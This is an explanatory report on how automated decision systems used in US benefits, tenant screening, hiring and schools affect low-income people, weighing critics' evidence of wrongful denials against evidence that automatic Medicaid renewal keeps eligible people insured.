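# Automated Decision Systems and Low-Income People: Effects on Work, Housing, Learning and Benefits

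## What these systems are and where they meet low-income people

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces a score, flag, ranking or price that influences one. Public agencies use it to determine who qualifies for food aid or how much home care a disabled person gets. Landlords use it to screen rental applicants, employers to hire and to fill shifts, and school districts to predict which pupils will drop out. Most people encounter one of these systems eventually, but people with low incomes encounter more of them because public aid requires repeated checks on income, household and identity that better-off people don't face.

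In the main American count, a low income is one below 200 percent of the federal poverty line. *Inescapable AI*, a 2024 report by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, estimates that 92 million people have incomes this low and that essentially all of them are exposed to at least one system. A person is exposed if they go through a process in which the software has some part, whether or not it changes the result.

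Two American programmes, Medicaid and SNAP, come up often. Medicaid, which the states run with federal money, is public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. TechTonic Justice counts 73 million low-income people exposed to automated decisions at some stage of Medicaid, from enrolment to the approval of treatments. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program or "food stamps", helps roughly 36 million people buy groceries, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. It costs more than $100 billion a year, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). The states run SNAP too, and a 2025 federal law will make many of them pay part of the cost if their payment error rate is too high. That rate is the share of aid dollars paid above or below the correct amount.

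### Why the definition has to be broad

Lawmakers often define these systems by technique. A 2022 New York City law, for example, names linear regression, neural networks, decision trees and random forests. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, objects that such lists require knowledge few judges or officials have, and that people looking for advanced technology overlook ordinary tools. One of her examples is an Excel spreadsheet containing a formula that Idaho used to cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court found the cut unconstitutional.

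Much of the recorded harm, probably most of it, comes from software no more sophisticated than that spreadsheet. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) class the benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded systems, which do not learn from data. They trace the platforms' typical failures to rules that were coded wrongly or policy that changed when it was translated into code. Michigan's MiDAS, which began checking unemployment claims for fraud in 2013, was hardly more sophisticated. It flagged any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however minor, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The balance may yet shift, partly because rule-based systems have had decades for their failures to come to light, while language models have only recently been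 used in casework.

The drawback of a broad definition is that it groups unlike systems together. Rystrøm and colleagues complain that researchers do this with "AI" and then draw conclusions about all such systems from one. An auditor can't read a neural network the way they can read a hand-coded rule, and that affects what a person can contest. *What's in a Name*, from the American privacy group EPIC, recommends a broad general definition with named subsets under it. Richardson similarly proposes a wide definition for inquiries and inventories and a narrower one for laws that ban systems or require audits.

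### Six kinds of output

Rystrøm and colleagues classify systems by how they work internally. The people affected mostly encounter the outputs, and systems classified by output fall into six kinds.

A rule engine applies eligibility rules that people have written into code, such as approving a household of three if it earns less than the limit, and returns a yes, a no or an amount. Texas's TIERS platform does this when a family applies for benefits. People can read each rule, but thousands of them interact, and one that looks harmless can do damage. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses anyone out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

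A data match compares what a person has declared with a record held elsewhere and returns a hit or a mismatch. For example, a state may check the wages on a Medicaid renewal against a payroll database.

A risk score is a number that shows how likely something is. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, in which a program multiplies each fact about the family by a weight derived from past child-welfare records, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

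Priority rankings determine who comes first for something scarce, such as a place in subsidised housing for homeless people. Richardson cites an analysis that found racially biased outcomes in one housing system in Washington State. Unlike a score, a place in a ranking depends on everyone else in the queue, but agencies often build rankings from scores. Blake reports that Nevada's food-aid software gives possible payment errors a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the files most likely to contain a mistake.

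Pricing and scheduling software sets rents, wages and work schedules. In workplaces, it rarely looks like a separate product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes it as part of ordinary timekeeping and payroll programs, in the form of thresholds, automatic deductions and edits to recorded hours. For example, a payroll program might subtract half an hour for lunch from every shift, even when the worker didn't take a break.

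The newest systems are language models that read case files and produce flags or summaries for staff. Michigan's MiCARA checks SNAP cases for inconsistencies before the state pays. It uses Google's Vertex AI, a platform for generative and other machine-learning models, alongside conventional rule-based checks; the state says it uses no public-facing generative AI. Blake reports that in three months MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $8.60 a case. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wants to know whether it has trouble with complicated applications or those of second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Other states are also buying AI systems, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch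 SNAP errors* (2026) describes millions of dollars going to untested ones.

Any of the six kinds of system can advise staff or replace them. In auto-adjudication, the computer issues the decision without staff review. Michigan says that an eligibility specialist makes every SNAP decision, whereas a claimant accused by MiDAS had to file an appeal before a person looked at the case. The kinds can also overlap. Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month, which would make it a rule engine with rules that no person wrote.

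### From the application form to the appeal

Imagine a mother who packs boxes in a warehouse, delivers takeaways at weekends, and applies for SNAP and Medicaid.

An applicant's record starts with what she types and uploads. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) quotes a description of a mother who would spend more than an hour on a form for food and cash aid that does not work on her phone, then 45 minutes on a separate form for Medicaid. Each extra form is another chance to enter a figure slightly differently, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that people can lose aid they qualify for because of a small discrepancy between two applications. The Lever's *Rage Against the Algorithm* follows a single father in Texas who was eligible for several benefits but got none. A helpline told him that the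 state had rejected his paperwork and that he had to reapply. Legal-aid lawyers later learned that the state's automated verification system had made repeated errors.

Next the agency matches her record against others. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How to Streamline Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP* lists quarterly wage data and The Work Number, a database owned by the credit bureau Equifax, as sources for checking income. Her warehouse job will probably appear there, but her delivery work may not. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) says gig workers are more likely to be missing from employment databases, and warns of inaccuracies in The Work Number that people find hard to contest. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, describes states demanding an explanation even when the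 match is correct and the person's income is still under the limit, because the person moved from Walmart to Target or worked extra shifts over the holidays.

The system then applies a rule or calculates a score, and a mistake in the method can produce a wrong answer even from accurate data. Suppose the mother had earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit for the remaining seven weeks. Income averaging spreads her earnings evenly across the quarter, at $300 a week, so her seven truthful reports of no earnings look like attempts to hide income. MiDAS averaged income in much this way instead of using individual pay cheques.

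A score affects someone only once a threshold is set. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.73 and a threshold of 0.80. If the threshold were 0.70, the same person would fall on the other side of it. Data matches have thresholds too. A state can ignore a gap of a few dollars between two income figures or, as MiDAS did, treat every gap as suspect. No threshold is simply correct, because a low one flags honest people and a high one misses real problems. But an agency can still choose badly or leave the choice to a vendor.

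The next step is to notify the person, which can go wrong. Medicaid systems built by the consultancy Deloitte have generated incorrect notices and sent paperwork to the wrong addresses, according to Truthout's *Error-Ridden Tech Plagues Millions of US Medicaid Recipients*. Under MiDAS, claimants had ten days to reply. If the letter goes to the mother's old flat, she misses the deadline and the agency can close her case for not answering, without anyone deciding whether she earns too much. Even if the letter arrives, it may not name the database behind the disputed figure, so she cannot tell which record to correct.

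Her last chance is the appeal, and Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. She may never learn the reason for the decision. She may get a reason but no evidence to check it against, or have the evidence but nowhere to take it. The reviewer may have no clear standard to apply. Or she may win without anyone correcting the record, so the next data match can bring the same error back. A hearing before a judge does not fix all of these problems. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, told States Newsroom that MiDAS claimants did reach a judge, but that the system's findings could not be explained, which made the human review meaningless.

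### False positives, wrongful denials and procedural denials

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, for example as a fraudster, a bad tenant or a likely dropout. A wrongful denial is a decision to refuse or end something a person was entitled to. In a procedural denial, the agency refuses a person for missing a step, such as attending an interview or submitting a document, rather than for failing the eligibility test.

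In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 benefit applications are fraudulent. The software catches 18 of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 honest ones.

| Group among 1,000 imaginary applications | Number | Error |
|---|---:|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged | 18 | None |
| Honest but flagged as fraud | 49 | False positive |
| Entitled to aid but refused over a wrong income figure | 30 | Wrongful denial |
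| Refused over a missed interview or document | 120 | Procedural denial |

Of the 67 people the software flags, 49, or 73 percent, have done nothing wrong, even though it gets 95 percent of honest applicants right. Fraud is so rare that a small error rate among the many honest applicants produces more flags than a high success rate among the few dishonest ones. A stricter threshold might cut the false positives to about ten, but the software might then catch only 12 of the 20 frauds. Gilman adds that because fraud is rare, programmers have little good data for building a detector.

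Procedural denials are harder to judge. Perhaps 80 of the 120 people in the last row would have passed the eligibility test if they had reached it. A denial was also wrongful if the agency sent the letter to the wrong address. If the letter arrived and the person forgot about it, the agency followed its rules, but an eligible family still goes without benefits.

### Why a low income raises the stakes

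Many of these errors depend on assumptions that fit people with steady salaries. Someone who earns the same wage every month loses nothing when software averages it. Lein, Borah and colleagues, in *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, note that Americans living on less than two dollars a day get their income from irregular, usually short-term jobs, so an average poorly describes what they earn in any particular week.

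Software that matches records by name can attach a stranger's debt or court record to an applicant, and software that matches by address can mistake two families sharing a flat for one household. The second error matters for SNAP, which generally counts people as one household only if they buy and prepare food together, because address databases don't record that.

Some states run what Digital Government Hub calls integrated eligibility systems, which apply automated rules to Medicaid and other programmes together. This spares families who rely on several programmes some duplicate forms, but one wrong entry can affect both their food aid and their health insurance in the same week.

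Axios reports that people wrongly denied benefits can go months without them even when they later regain eligibility. Many poor families already carry medical debt and overdue rent, as Lein and colleagues point out, and have nothing to live on while they wait. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of fraud in Michigan, told States Newsroom that some of those who need to appeal have no computer or cannot meet the deadlines.

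*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) argues that the harm these systems do depends on who bears the consequences of a false positive. Los Angeles County uses predictions to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so a wrong prediction costs the county money it might have spent on somebody else. In Michigan, a claimant who was wrongly flagged had to repay benefits, with penalties, or prove that the computer was mistaken.

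## The case that these systems restrict poor people's chances

*Inescapable AI*, published by TechTonic Justice in 2024, makes the broadest version of the critics' case. It argues that governments, landlords, employers and schools use these systems in ways that narrow poor people's opportunities in every basic part of life. Kevin De Liban, who wrote it, founded TechTonic Justice the same year. He had worked for 12 years as a legal aid lawyer in Arkansas. In *AI Failure*, a 2025 CXOTalk interview, he traces his interest in automated decisions to 2016, when the state replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm and cut the home care of his disabled and elderly clients. He fought the change in court and won.

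He argues that software lets a minor official or a private firm act on thousands of people at once. Those people seldom learn the reasons, so they can rarely challenge the decisions, and the officials and vendors lose little when a system fails. He also argues that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because many of the systems serve a purpose that is bad for poor people, such as spending less on them.

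Much of this argument predates TechTonic Justice. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks examined three American systems: Indiana's automated welfare applications, a ranking of homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and the Allegheny child-welfare score. She called the result a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions to which American counties once sent people who asked for relief. Michele Gilman's *Poverty Lawgorithms* (2020) helps lawyers with poor clients recognise when software is behind an eviction or a lost benefit. Alston (2019), the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in *Extreme poverty and human rights* that governments risked stumbling "zombie-like" into a digital welfare dystopia. He drew on visits to the United States and Britain and on some 60 submissions from governments, campaign groups and academics. These sources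 help identify what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

### Acting on thousands at once

Landlords, supervisors and caseworkers have always made bad decisions, but each deals with a limited number of people, perhaps a few hundred according to De Liban's *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* (2025). Suppose 200 caseworkers handle 300 cases each, and one misreads the rule on student earnings. The mistake can reach 300 households, and an applicant who tries again may get a different caseworker. If a programmer writes the same misreading into the state's rule engine, it applies to all 60,000 households, and anyone who reapplies gets the same answer.

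De Liban is also concerned about who gains this reach. TechTonic Justice argues that without software, only elected officials, executives and senior civil servants could make decisions for masses of people, generally through a formal process with at least a little outside scrutiny. Now a lower-level manager can do so informally by buying or adjusting a system. Alston came across officials who had moved services online without significant policy discussion, on the grounds that the change was merely administrative. Some governments had not passed a law first. India originally ran Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, without a legal framework, and the Netherlands at first had no legal basis for SyRI, a system for finding welfare fraud. As Alston points out, without a bill there is no debate in the legislature, where someone might have noticed a bad assumption.

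TechTonic Justice gives three American examples: Arkansas cut care for 4,000 disabled people, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and 4 million people in Texas were at risk of losing health insurance. It says that most of the harm came within months of each system's launch. The much larger Texas figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because it counts people at risk rather than people who suffered a cut or an accusation.

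Alston's cases from other rich countries suggest that the problem extends beyond the United States. Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014, and a year later the province's auditor reported 1,132 errors in eligibility and payments, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get claimants treated fairly, so some of them could see that the system was wrong but had no legitimate way to correct it. In 2018 Sweden had to roll back a digital system at its employment service because as many as 15 percent of the system's decisions were probably incorrect.

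Scale also magnifies good decisions. A programmer can correct the rule on student earnings for all 60,000 households in an afternoon, whereas retraining 200 caseworkers could take months. To show that scale leads to harm, the critics therefore have to explain why mistakes enter these systems and stay there.

### Hidden reasons and weak remedies

Part of their explanation is secrecy. De Liban writes that agencies and companies often have no duty to disclose that they use such a system, and that those that do may withhold the details a person would need to understand the result. Gilman wrote a guide for this reason. When a landlord refuses to rent a flat to a tenant, she and her lawyer may not think to ask whether a screening company scored her. Alston found that the workings of risk scores were often secret, and he describes citizens becoming more visible to their governments "but not the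 other way around".

Sometimes officials don't understand these systems either. De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half, Arkansas had no one on staff who could explain how its home-care algorithm worked, and that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. A disclosure law would have helped little there until someone understood the algorithm well enough to describe it.

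Even when people know about the software, its apparent sophistication can make a decision harder to challenge. De Liban calls this a "cloak of rationality". People who lose home care after a state announces that it will spend less can argue about the budget. But when an algorithm assigns someone fewer hours than before, the cut looks like a measurement of need, and she must dispute a statistical method she has never seen.

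Low-income people are also in a weak position to deal with these systems. Alston cites a 2019 survey in which 44 percent of Americans with incomes below $30,000 did not use high-speed internet at home, compared with 27 percent of the whole population. Designers often assume that claimants have official papers to hand and can upload them, or that they have a credit history. Some assume that every claimant has readable fingerprints, though decades of manual labour can wear them away.

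Rigid rules add to the harm. In Australia, jobseekers report their required activities on a digital dashboard, and if they miss an obligation, their payments can be suspended without any human decision. A caseworker might excuse a claimant who was late because a child fell ill, but a program can only do so if that exception was built in. Alston argues that because of such systems, applicants now have to convince the state, usually online, that they deserve help, whereas the state used to owe citizens an explanation of how it would secure them a decent standard of living. This account makes the paper-based past sound better than it was. Alston himself cites Charles Reich, an American law professor who was already complaining in the 1960s about controls that welfare recipients faced and other citizens did not.

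De Liban also argues that the usual penalties for failure do not work when the victims are poor. He says that failing Medicaid and unemployment systems did not become political liabilities for the governors of Texas and Florida. One large developer of Medicaid eligibility systems has won $6 billion in contracts even though its products failed in similar ways in several states. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, most low-income people cannot afford a lawyer, and legal aid offices may not have enough staff to meet the demand.

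Opponents of these systems have won victories, including De Liban's, but these can be fragile. In 2019, Kenya required a biometric identity card for public services. Its High Court issued an interim order that registration must be voluntary and that the government could not withhold services from people who did not register. According to Alston, the government was soon reported to be threatening unregistered people with the loss of benefits and the right to vote.

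### When the software works as intended

A system can apply its rule correctly to every person and still leave them worse off. Engineers are least able to answer this part of the critics' case, because fixing errors does not address it. De Liban gives the example of hiring. Large employers use software to sift CVs, assess video interviews and monitor the people they hire, and he sees nothing in the process designed to benefit the applicant. He does not think most of the people involved are malicious. He told CXOTalk that some systems are built to do harm, but that others make life easier for a landlord or a manager and, in doing so, make it harder for somebody else.

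That claim is too strong if it covers every use. An applicant with an unfashionable CV might do better with software than with a recruiter who skims the pile for familiar universities. The claim is more convincing for public benefits, where the budget often shows the purpose. Alston observes that governments present digitisation as a modern convenience while cutting welfare spending, narrowing eligibility and imposing harsher penalties for breaking conditions. They justify this as efficiency or as a fight against fraud, although he found that they frequently overstate the extent of fraud. He adds that much of what looks like fraud comes from confusing rules, so a government that searches its databases hard enough will find some inconsistency to hold against almost anyone, and can keep it on file indefinitely.

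Eubanks argues that Allegheny County's score measured poverty and treated it as a sign of danger to children. The county's data came largely from public services. A mother who gets drug treatment or counselling through a public programme leaves a record, while one who pays a private clinic does not, so two families with the same troubles can receive different scores even when every record is accurate. Eubanks also argues that officials try such tools on poor people first because they have less power to refuse. Alston likewise argues that governments impose conditions and intrusions on welfare recipients that they could never have piloted on better-off people.

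De Liban (2025) argues in *Austerity Intelligence* that these systems also reduce poor people's political influence. People who lose a benefit spend hours on the phone and in food-bank queues, which leaves them less time to attend meetings or vote. The politicians who could correct the system then face fewer political consequences when it fails again. This feedback loop is plausible, but he does not measure any part of it.

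The critics argue that software makes benefit cuts quicker, cheaper and easier to present as a purely technical matter. They may be right, though a legislature determined to save money can also do so with paper forms. Alston shows mainly that digitisation and austerity have often occurred together. Showing that one helped to cause the other would require comparing places that cut benefits with new software to places that cut them without it.

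De Liban also asserts that nobody has used AI to widen access to jobs, housing, health care, education or benefits on a scale that matches the harm. His legal aid background matters here because legal aid lawyers meet people whose benefits have stopped. Someone whose health insurance a computer renewed overnight, with no form to fill in, has no reason to call a lawyer and may not even know about the renewal.

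### What the count of 92 million measures

TechTonic Justice's headline figure of 92 million is based on separate estimates for 12 areas of life. One of these areas is Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans.

| Area | Low-income people exposed | What puts them in the count |
|---|---:|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Enrolment, home-care assessments or approval of treatments |
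| SNAP | 42 million | Eligibility checks or fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million | Landlords' background screening |
| Work | 32.4 million | Hiring, monitoring and evaluation, or pay set by software |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Approval of treatments |
| Medicare Advantage | 16.5 million | Approval of treatments |
| Schools | 13.25 million | Predictions of dropping out or of crime |
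| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | Current or planned uses, including asset checks |
| Language services | 5 million | Machine translation in public offices, clinics and courts |
| Domestic violence | 2 million | Police assessments of the risk of further violence |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million | Eligibility, identity checks or fraud detection |
| Child welfare | 72,000 | Predictions of neglect |

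The rows add up to about 266 million, nearly three times the number of low-income people in the country, because most people are counted in several rows. A warehouse worker who rents a flat and receives SNAP and Medicaid would be counted four times, and her teenage son might add another entry under schools. De Liban acknowledges the overlap. He claims that AI decides at least one important part of life for everyone with a low income, but not that it decides all of the listed parts for everyone.

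TechTonic Justice reached its work figure of 32.4 million by adding two groups. The first is at least 24.4 million low-wage workers whose employers use AI to hire, watch, manage or evaluate them. The second is 8 million low-wage gig workers who work full-time and whose pay is set by AI. The second count is cautious because it leaves out part-time gig workers, such as someone who delivers takeaways only at weekends, even though an app sets their pay too.

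TechTonic Justice estimates that 16.3 million low-income households are exposed to landlords' screening, or 39.8 million people at about 2.4 per household. That is roughly a third of the country's renters, whom TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) puts at more than 122 million. The share is credible because more than 90 percent of landlords require applicants to go through screening, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*. But screening happens when people apply for a home, and a count of renting households probably includes many that last applied years ago, as well as children who have never applied.

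The Nation's *We All Hate AI, but if You're Poor, It Can Really Ruin Your Life* describes the largest figure, 73 million, as the number of people enrolled in Medicaid, and reports TechTonic Justice's finding that every state uses AI to determine who is eligible. If every state does, everyone enrolled is exposed. The SNAP figure also appears to count enrolment. Enrolment is an odd measure of harm because it leaves out people whom the software wrongly turns away, and the estimate would fall if a state wrongly removed 10,000 families from SNAP.

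These totals also depend on what counts as AI. TechTonic Justice's broad definition includes decades of older automation, so the 73 million figure is not a count of people assessed by machine-learning models. The row for disability benefits includes uses that the Social Security Administration has only planned. Elsewhere the definition leads to an undercount. The housing figure leaves out people affected only by rent-setting software, and the schools figure leaves out pupils whom schools only monitor.

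A more serious problem is that the headline describes people as having some basic aspect of their lives "decided by AI", while the separate estimates count people "exposed to AI-related decision-making". Journalists have mostly repeated the headline. Surveys of landlords give some idea of how far exposure differs from decision. In California, Georgia and North Carolina, TechEquity (2025) found that 57.5 to 65 percent of landlords had received AI screening reports, while 35 to 38 percent had followed the recommendation without reviewing it. TechEquity warns that the samples were modest, with only 100 landlords each in Georgia and North Carolina. Even a landlord who follows a recommendation might have chosen the same tenant without it.

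The possible measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. A state uses software to decide whether to renew Medicaid for each of 1,000 people, and a researcher somehow learns what a caseworker with a paper file would have decided in each case.

| What happened to the 1,000 people | Number | Did the software change the decision? | Was the decision wrong? |
|---|---:|---|---|
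| Kept cover, as with a caseworker | 830 | No | No |
| Lost cover because they earned too much, as with a caseworker | 50 | No | No |
| Lost cover although entitled, as with a caseworker | 20 | No | Yes |
| Kept cover they were entitled to, where a caseworker would have refused over a missing payslip | 60 | Yes | No |
| Lost cover although entitled, where a caseworker would have renewed it | 30 | Yes | Yes |
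| Lost cover because they earned too much, where a caseworker would have missed it | 10 | Yes | No |

All 1,000 people are exposed to the software, which changed the decision for 100 of them. Fifty people wrongly lost their insurance, 30 of them because of the software. Caseworkers would have wrongly refused 80 people, including 60 whom the software spared, so in this state the software did more good than harm. If the software had instead caused 60 wrongful denials and prevented 30, there would have been 80 wrongful denials with it and 50 without it. The number of people exposed would be 1,000 in both cases.

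TechTonic Justice concedes that the decisions "may not be universally negative", which is hard to reconcile with a headline figure that readers will take as a count of victims. The figure does support the argument from scale, because it gives a rough idea of how many people a faulty or hostile system could reach. For Medicaid, that is tens of millions. Determining how many people such systems have actually hurt requires case records and audits.

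### What the critics want

De Liban told Axios that he sympathises with governments that want to be more efficient, but that officials should either vet a system properly or run the programme with simpler technology.

TechTonic Justice's *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* (2025) sets out how an agency should vet a system. Before signing a contract, the agency should find out what data and criteria the system uses, check the vendor's record independently and project how the system would affect the people the agency serves. The contract should define failure and let the agency hold the vendor accountable for it. The people affected should have a formal say, including over whether to support the project at all, and the agency should consider childcare and transport so they can take part. Once the system is running, staff must be able to override it and to do the same job without it.

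Other passages go well beyond vetting. TechTonic Justice describes several uses of AI as illegitimate, including cutting public benefits, accusing low-income people of fraud and deciding who is eligible for services, because they have repeatedly failed and seriously harmed the people involved. In *Austerity Intelligence*, De Liban urges campaigners to treat AI as an illegitimate way to make any key decision about someone's life. Under his broad definition of AI, this would rule out the software that checks whether a household of three earns less than the Medicaid limit, and states would have to replace many of the systems they use to run Medicaid. The demand for vetting is easier to defend, because it would allow that software once the agency had tested it and would have stopped Arkansas from relying on an algorithm that nobody on its staff understood.

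Alston is less hostile to the technology. He thinks it could greatly improve poor people's lives if governments began by asking how to raise their standard of living and stopped obsessing about fraud and savings. He wants a genuine alternative for people who cannot or will not go online, training and equipment for those who want to, and systems that claimants help design and evaluate. Like De Liban, he wants binding regulation, and he considers the industry's codes of ethics a poor substitute.

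Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* proposes requiring landlords and screening companies to rigorously justify any information they use to reject an applicant. Upturn opposes an official list of "fair" criteria because it considers the underlying records discriminatory. Under its proposal, a landlord who wanted to reject applicants over old eviction filings would have to show that the filings were a sound reason to do so, rather than cite a government-approved checklist.

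TechTonic Justice warns agencies that the cost of testing, oversight and appeals is likely to reduce what a system saves, and tells them to consider whether they would still save money. A small county office may well conclude that it would not, and under De Liban's rule it should then leave the decisions to its caseworkers.

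## The case for automating decisions about the poor

Supporters of automation fall into two groups. Administrators and advocates of "programme integrity" want accurate payments, less fraud, consistent treatment and relief for overworked staff. Access reformers, such as the non-profit Code for America, want software to enrol people and renew their benefits without paperwork. Both groups would match people against records the government already holds. They disagree mainly about missing or unclear records, where integrity advocates want the agency to demand proof and access reformers want it to ask for as little as possible.

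### Accurate payments and overworked offices

Writing for the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative think tank, Terryberry (2025) argues in *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States* that stricter eligibility checks would save states money. States made $10.5 billion in improper SNAP payments in fiscal year 2023, and the national payment error rate rose from 3.66 percent in 2014 to 10.93 percent in 2024. Terryberry blames states for not fully checking who is eligible and proposes frequently comparing recipients with wage, tax, prison and death records, and with lists of lottery winners. No caseworker could do this by hand for a million households. The improper payments include honest mistakes by claimants and agencies, but Terryberry presents them as a sign of rampant "waste, fraud, and abuse".

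Software could also help staff make fewer of those mistakes. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026), based on research in eight states, reports that workers commonly use more than a dozen systems, manuals and other tools to finish one case. One worker had more than 2,000 assigned tasks. Code for America built a browser extension for Washington, D.C., that warns caseworkers about possible payment errors. By the developer's own estimate, in its *2025 Impact Report*, the tool could cut the time spent on a case by nearly 30 percent.

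Administrators also value the uniformity that worries De Liban. Two families with the same recorded facts get the same decision, no matter which office they visit or how tired the caseworker is. This helps only if the rule and the records are right.

### How a state renews health insurance without a form

Automatic Medicaid renewal is the best example for reformers who want to improve access to benefits. States must regularly check whether enrollees still qualify, and federal law requires states to try to do this with existing data before asking enrollees for anything. Officials call this an *ex parte* renewal.

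The state first gathers the income data it already has on a household, for example from wage records or a SNAP file. The software then compares that income with the limit for each person. If someone still qualifies, the state renews their cover and sends a notice, which they need to answer only if the information is wrong. Otherwise, the state must send a form that asks only for what is missing. Most adults and children get at least 30 days to return it, then at least 10 days' notice before their cover ends. After that, they have another 90 days to return the form without reapplying.

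How many people this spares from paperwork depends on what evidence a state accepts. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 states enrol or renew people using an income check that SNAP has already done. Half of states renew people who report no income if the databases also show none.

States can also use the same data to end people's insurance. Fourteen states check incomes periodically between renewals, and only five of them give people at least 30 days to respond if a check suggests they no longer qualify. Temporary overtime could therefore put a warehouse worker's insurance at risk months before her renewal is due.

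### Does automatic renewal keep people insured?

The best evidence for automation comes from the months after March 2023, when states resumed Medicaid renewals suspended during the pandemic. In *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*, Luke Farrell reports that about 70 percent of the people who lost cover in the first months had not completed the paperwork. Farrell was on a six-person team from the United States Digital Service, a federal technology unit, that helped eight states repair their renewal software. The team read the rules in the software's code and looked for the points where eligible people dropped out. In one case, the code multiplied quarterly income by 12 instead of 4, so someone who earned $3,900 in a quarter would have appeared to earn $46,800 a year instead of $15,600.

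Farrell and four co-authors later compared California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin with states that had not received this help. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points, renewals of all kinds rose by 7.7 points, and procedural denials fell by 8.3 points. So the software renewed roughly 22 more people in every hundred, and about eight of them would otherwise have lost their cover. The other 14 would probably have kept it anyway, but would have had to return a form.

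Farrell was evaluating a project he had worked on, and the team had helped lagging states, which may have had more easy mistakes to fix. Earlier studies are less encouraging. Using census survey data from 2015 to 2019, when 14 states adopted automatic renewal, Nelson, Singer and Fung (2024) found no link between adoption and the share of eligible people enrolled (*Implementing automated Medicaid eligibility renewals was not associated with higher levels of program participation*). They estimated a rise of 0.66 percentage points for adults, with a margin of error from a 3.3-point fall to a 4.6-point rise. *Duration and Continuity of Medicaid Enrollment Before the COVID-19 Pandemic* links automatic reviews to less "churning", in which people lose cover and soon return, but also to shorter average spells of cover.

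These findings may differ for two reasons. Nelson and colleagues counted everyone eligible, including people who had never applied, whom automatic renewal cannot help. A state could also adopt automatic renewal but rarely use it. In July 2023, Pennsylvania renewed less than 5 percent of its enrollees automatically, while Oregon renewed 86 percent, though both had the same legal duty to try. But Nelson and colleagues also tested whether states with higher rates of successful automatic renewal did better and again found no link, so the matter isn't settled.

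During the pandemic recovery, federal waivers let states use more kinds of data for automatic renewals. Several waivers expired on June 30, 2025, and California and New Hampshire did not keep most of the flexibility the waivers had provided. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) reports figures for the quarters before and after the change, which show what can happen when automatic renewal shrinks.

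| Share of renewals | California, before | California, after | New Hampshire, before | New Hampshire, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Renewed automatically | 78.0% | 35.7% | 74.4% | 26.8% |
| Renewed by any route | 90.8% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 64.2% |

No other state's automatic renewal rate fell by more than 10 points. This evidence comes from only two states and not from an experiment, but the size and timing of the falls strongly suggest that paperwork played some part in them.

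Integrity advocates could reply that some of those people should have lost their cover. A higher renewal rate doesn't prove that everyone renewed still qualified. Paragon Health Institute (2026), a conservative research group, cites an estimate that 4.9 million enrollees did not qualify in 2019. That figure is the number of people enrolled under Medicaid's expansion to more low-income adults, minus a survey-based estimate of how many eligible people might plausibly be enrolled.

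That method has much the same weakness as income averaging. Nelson and colleagues, who used the same census survey, warn that the survey records annual income, while states judge eligibility by the month. A roofer with no work from December to March could properly qualify during the winter and still appear ineligible based on his annual income. Paragon Health Institute may be right that many ineligible people are enrolled, but someone would have to examine case files to show how many.

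### The 2023 household error

The same repair effort exposed a serious fault in software that tested households as a unit when the law required a separate test for each person. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about it on August 30, 2023.

CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) explains the rule with an imaginary mother, Maria, and her four-year-old son, John. Their household income is 200 percent of the federal poverty line. Their state's income limit is 133 percent for adults and 210 percent for children, so the state already has the information to establish that John qualifies. It must renew his coverage and send Maria a form about her own. John stays insured even if Maria loses her coverage because she never returns the form.

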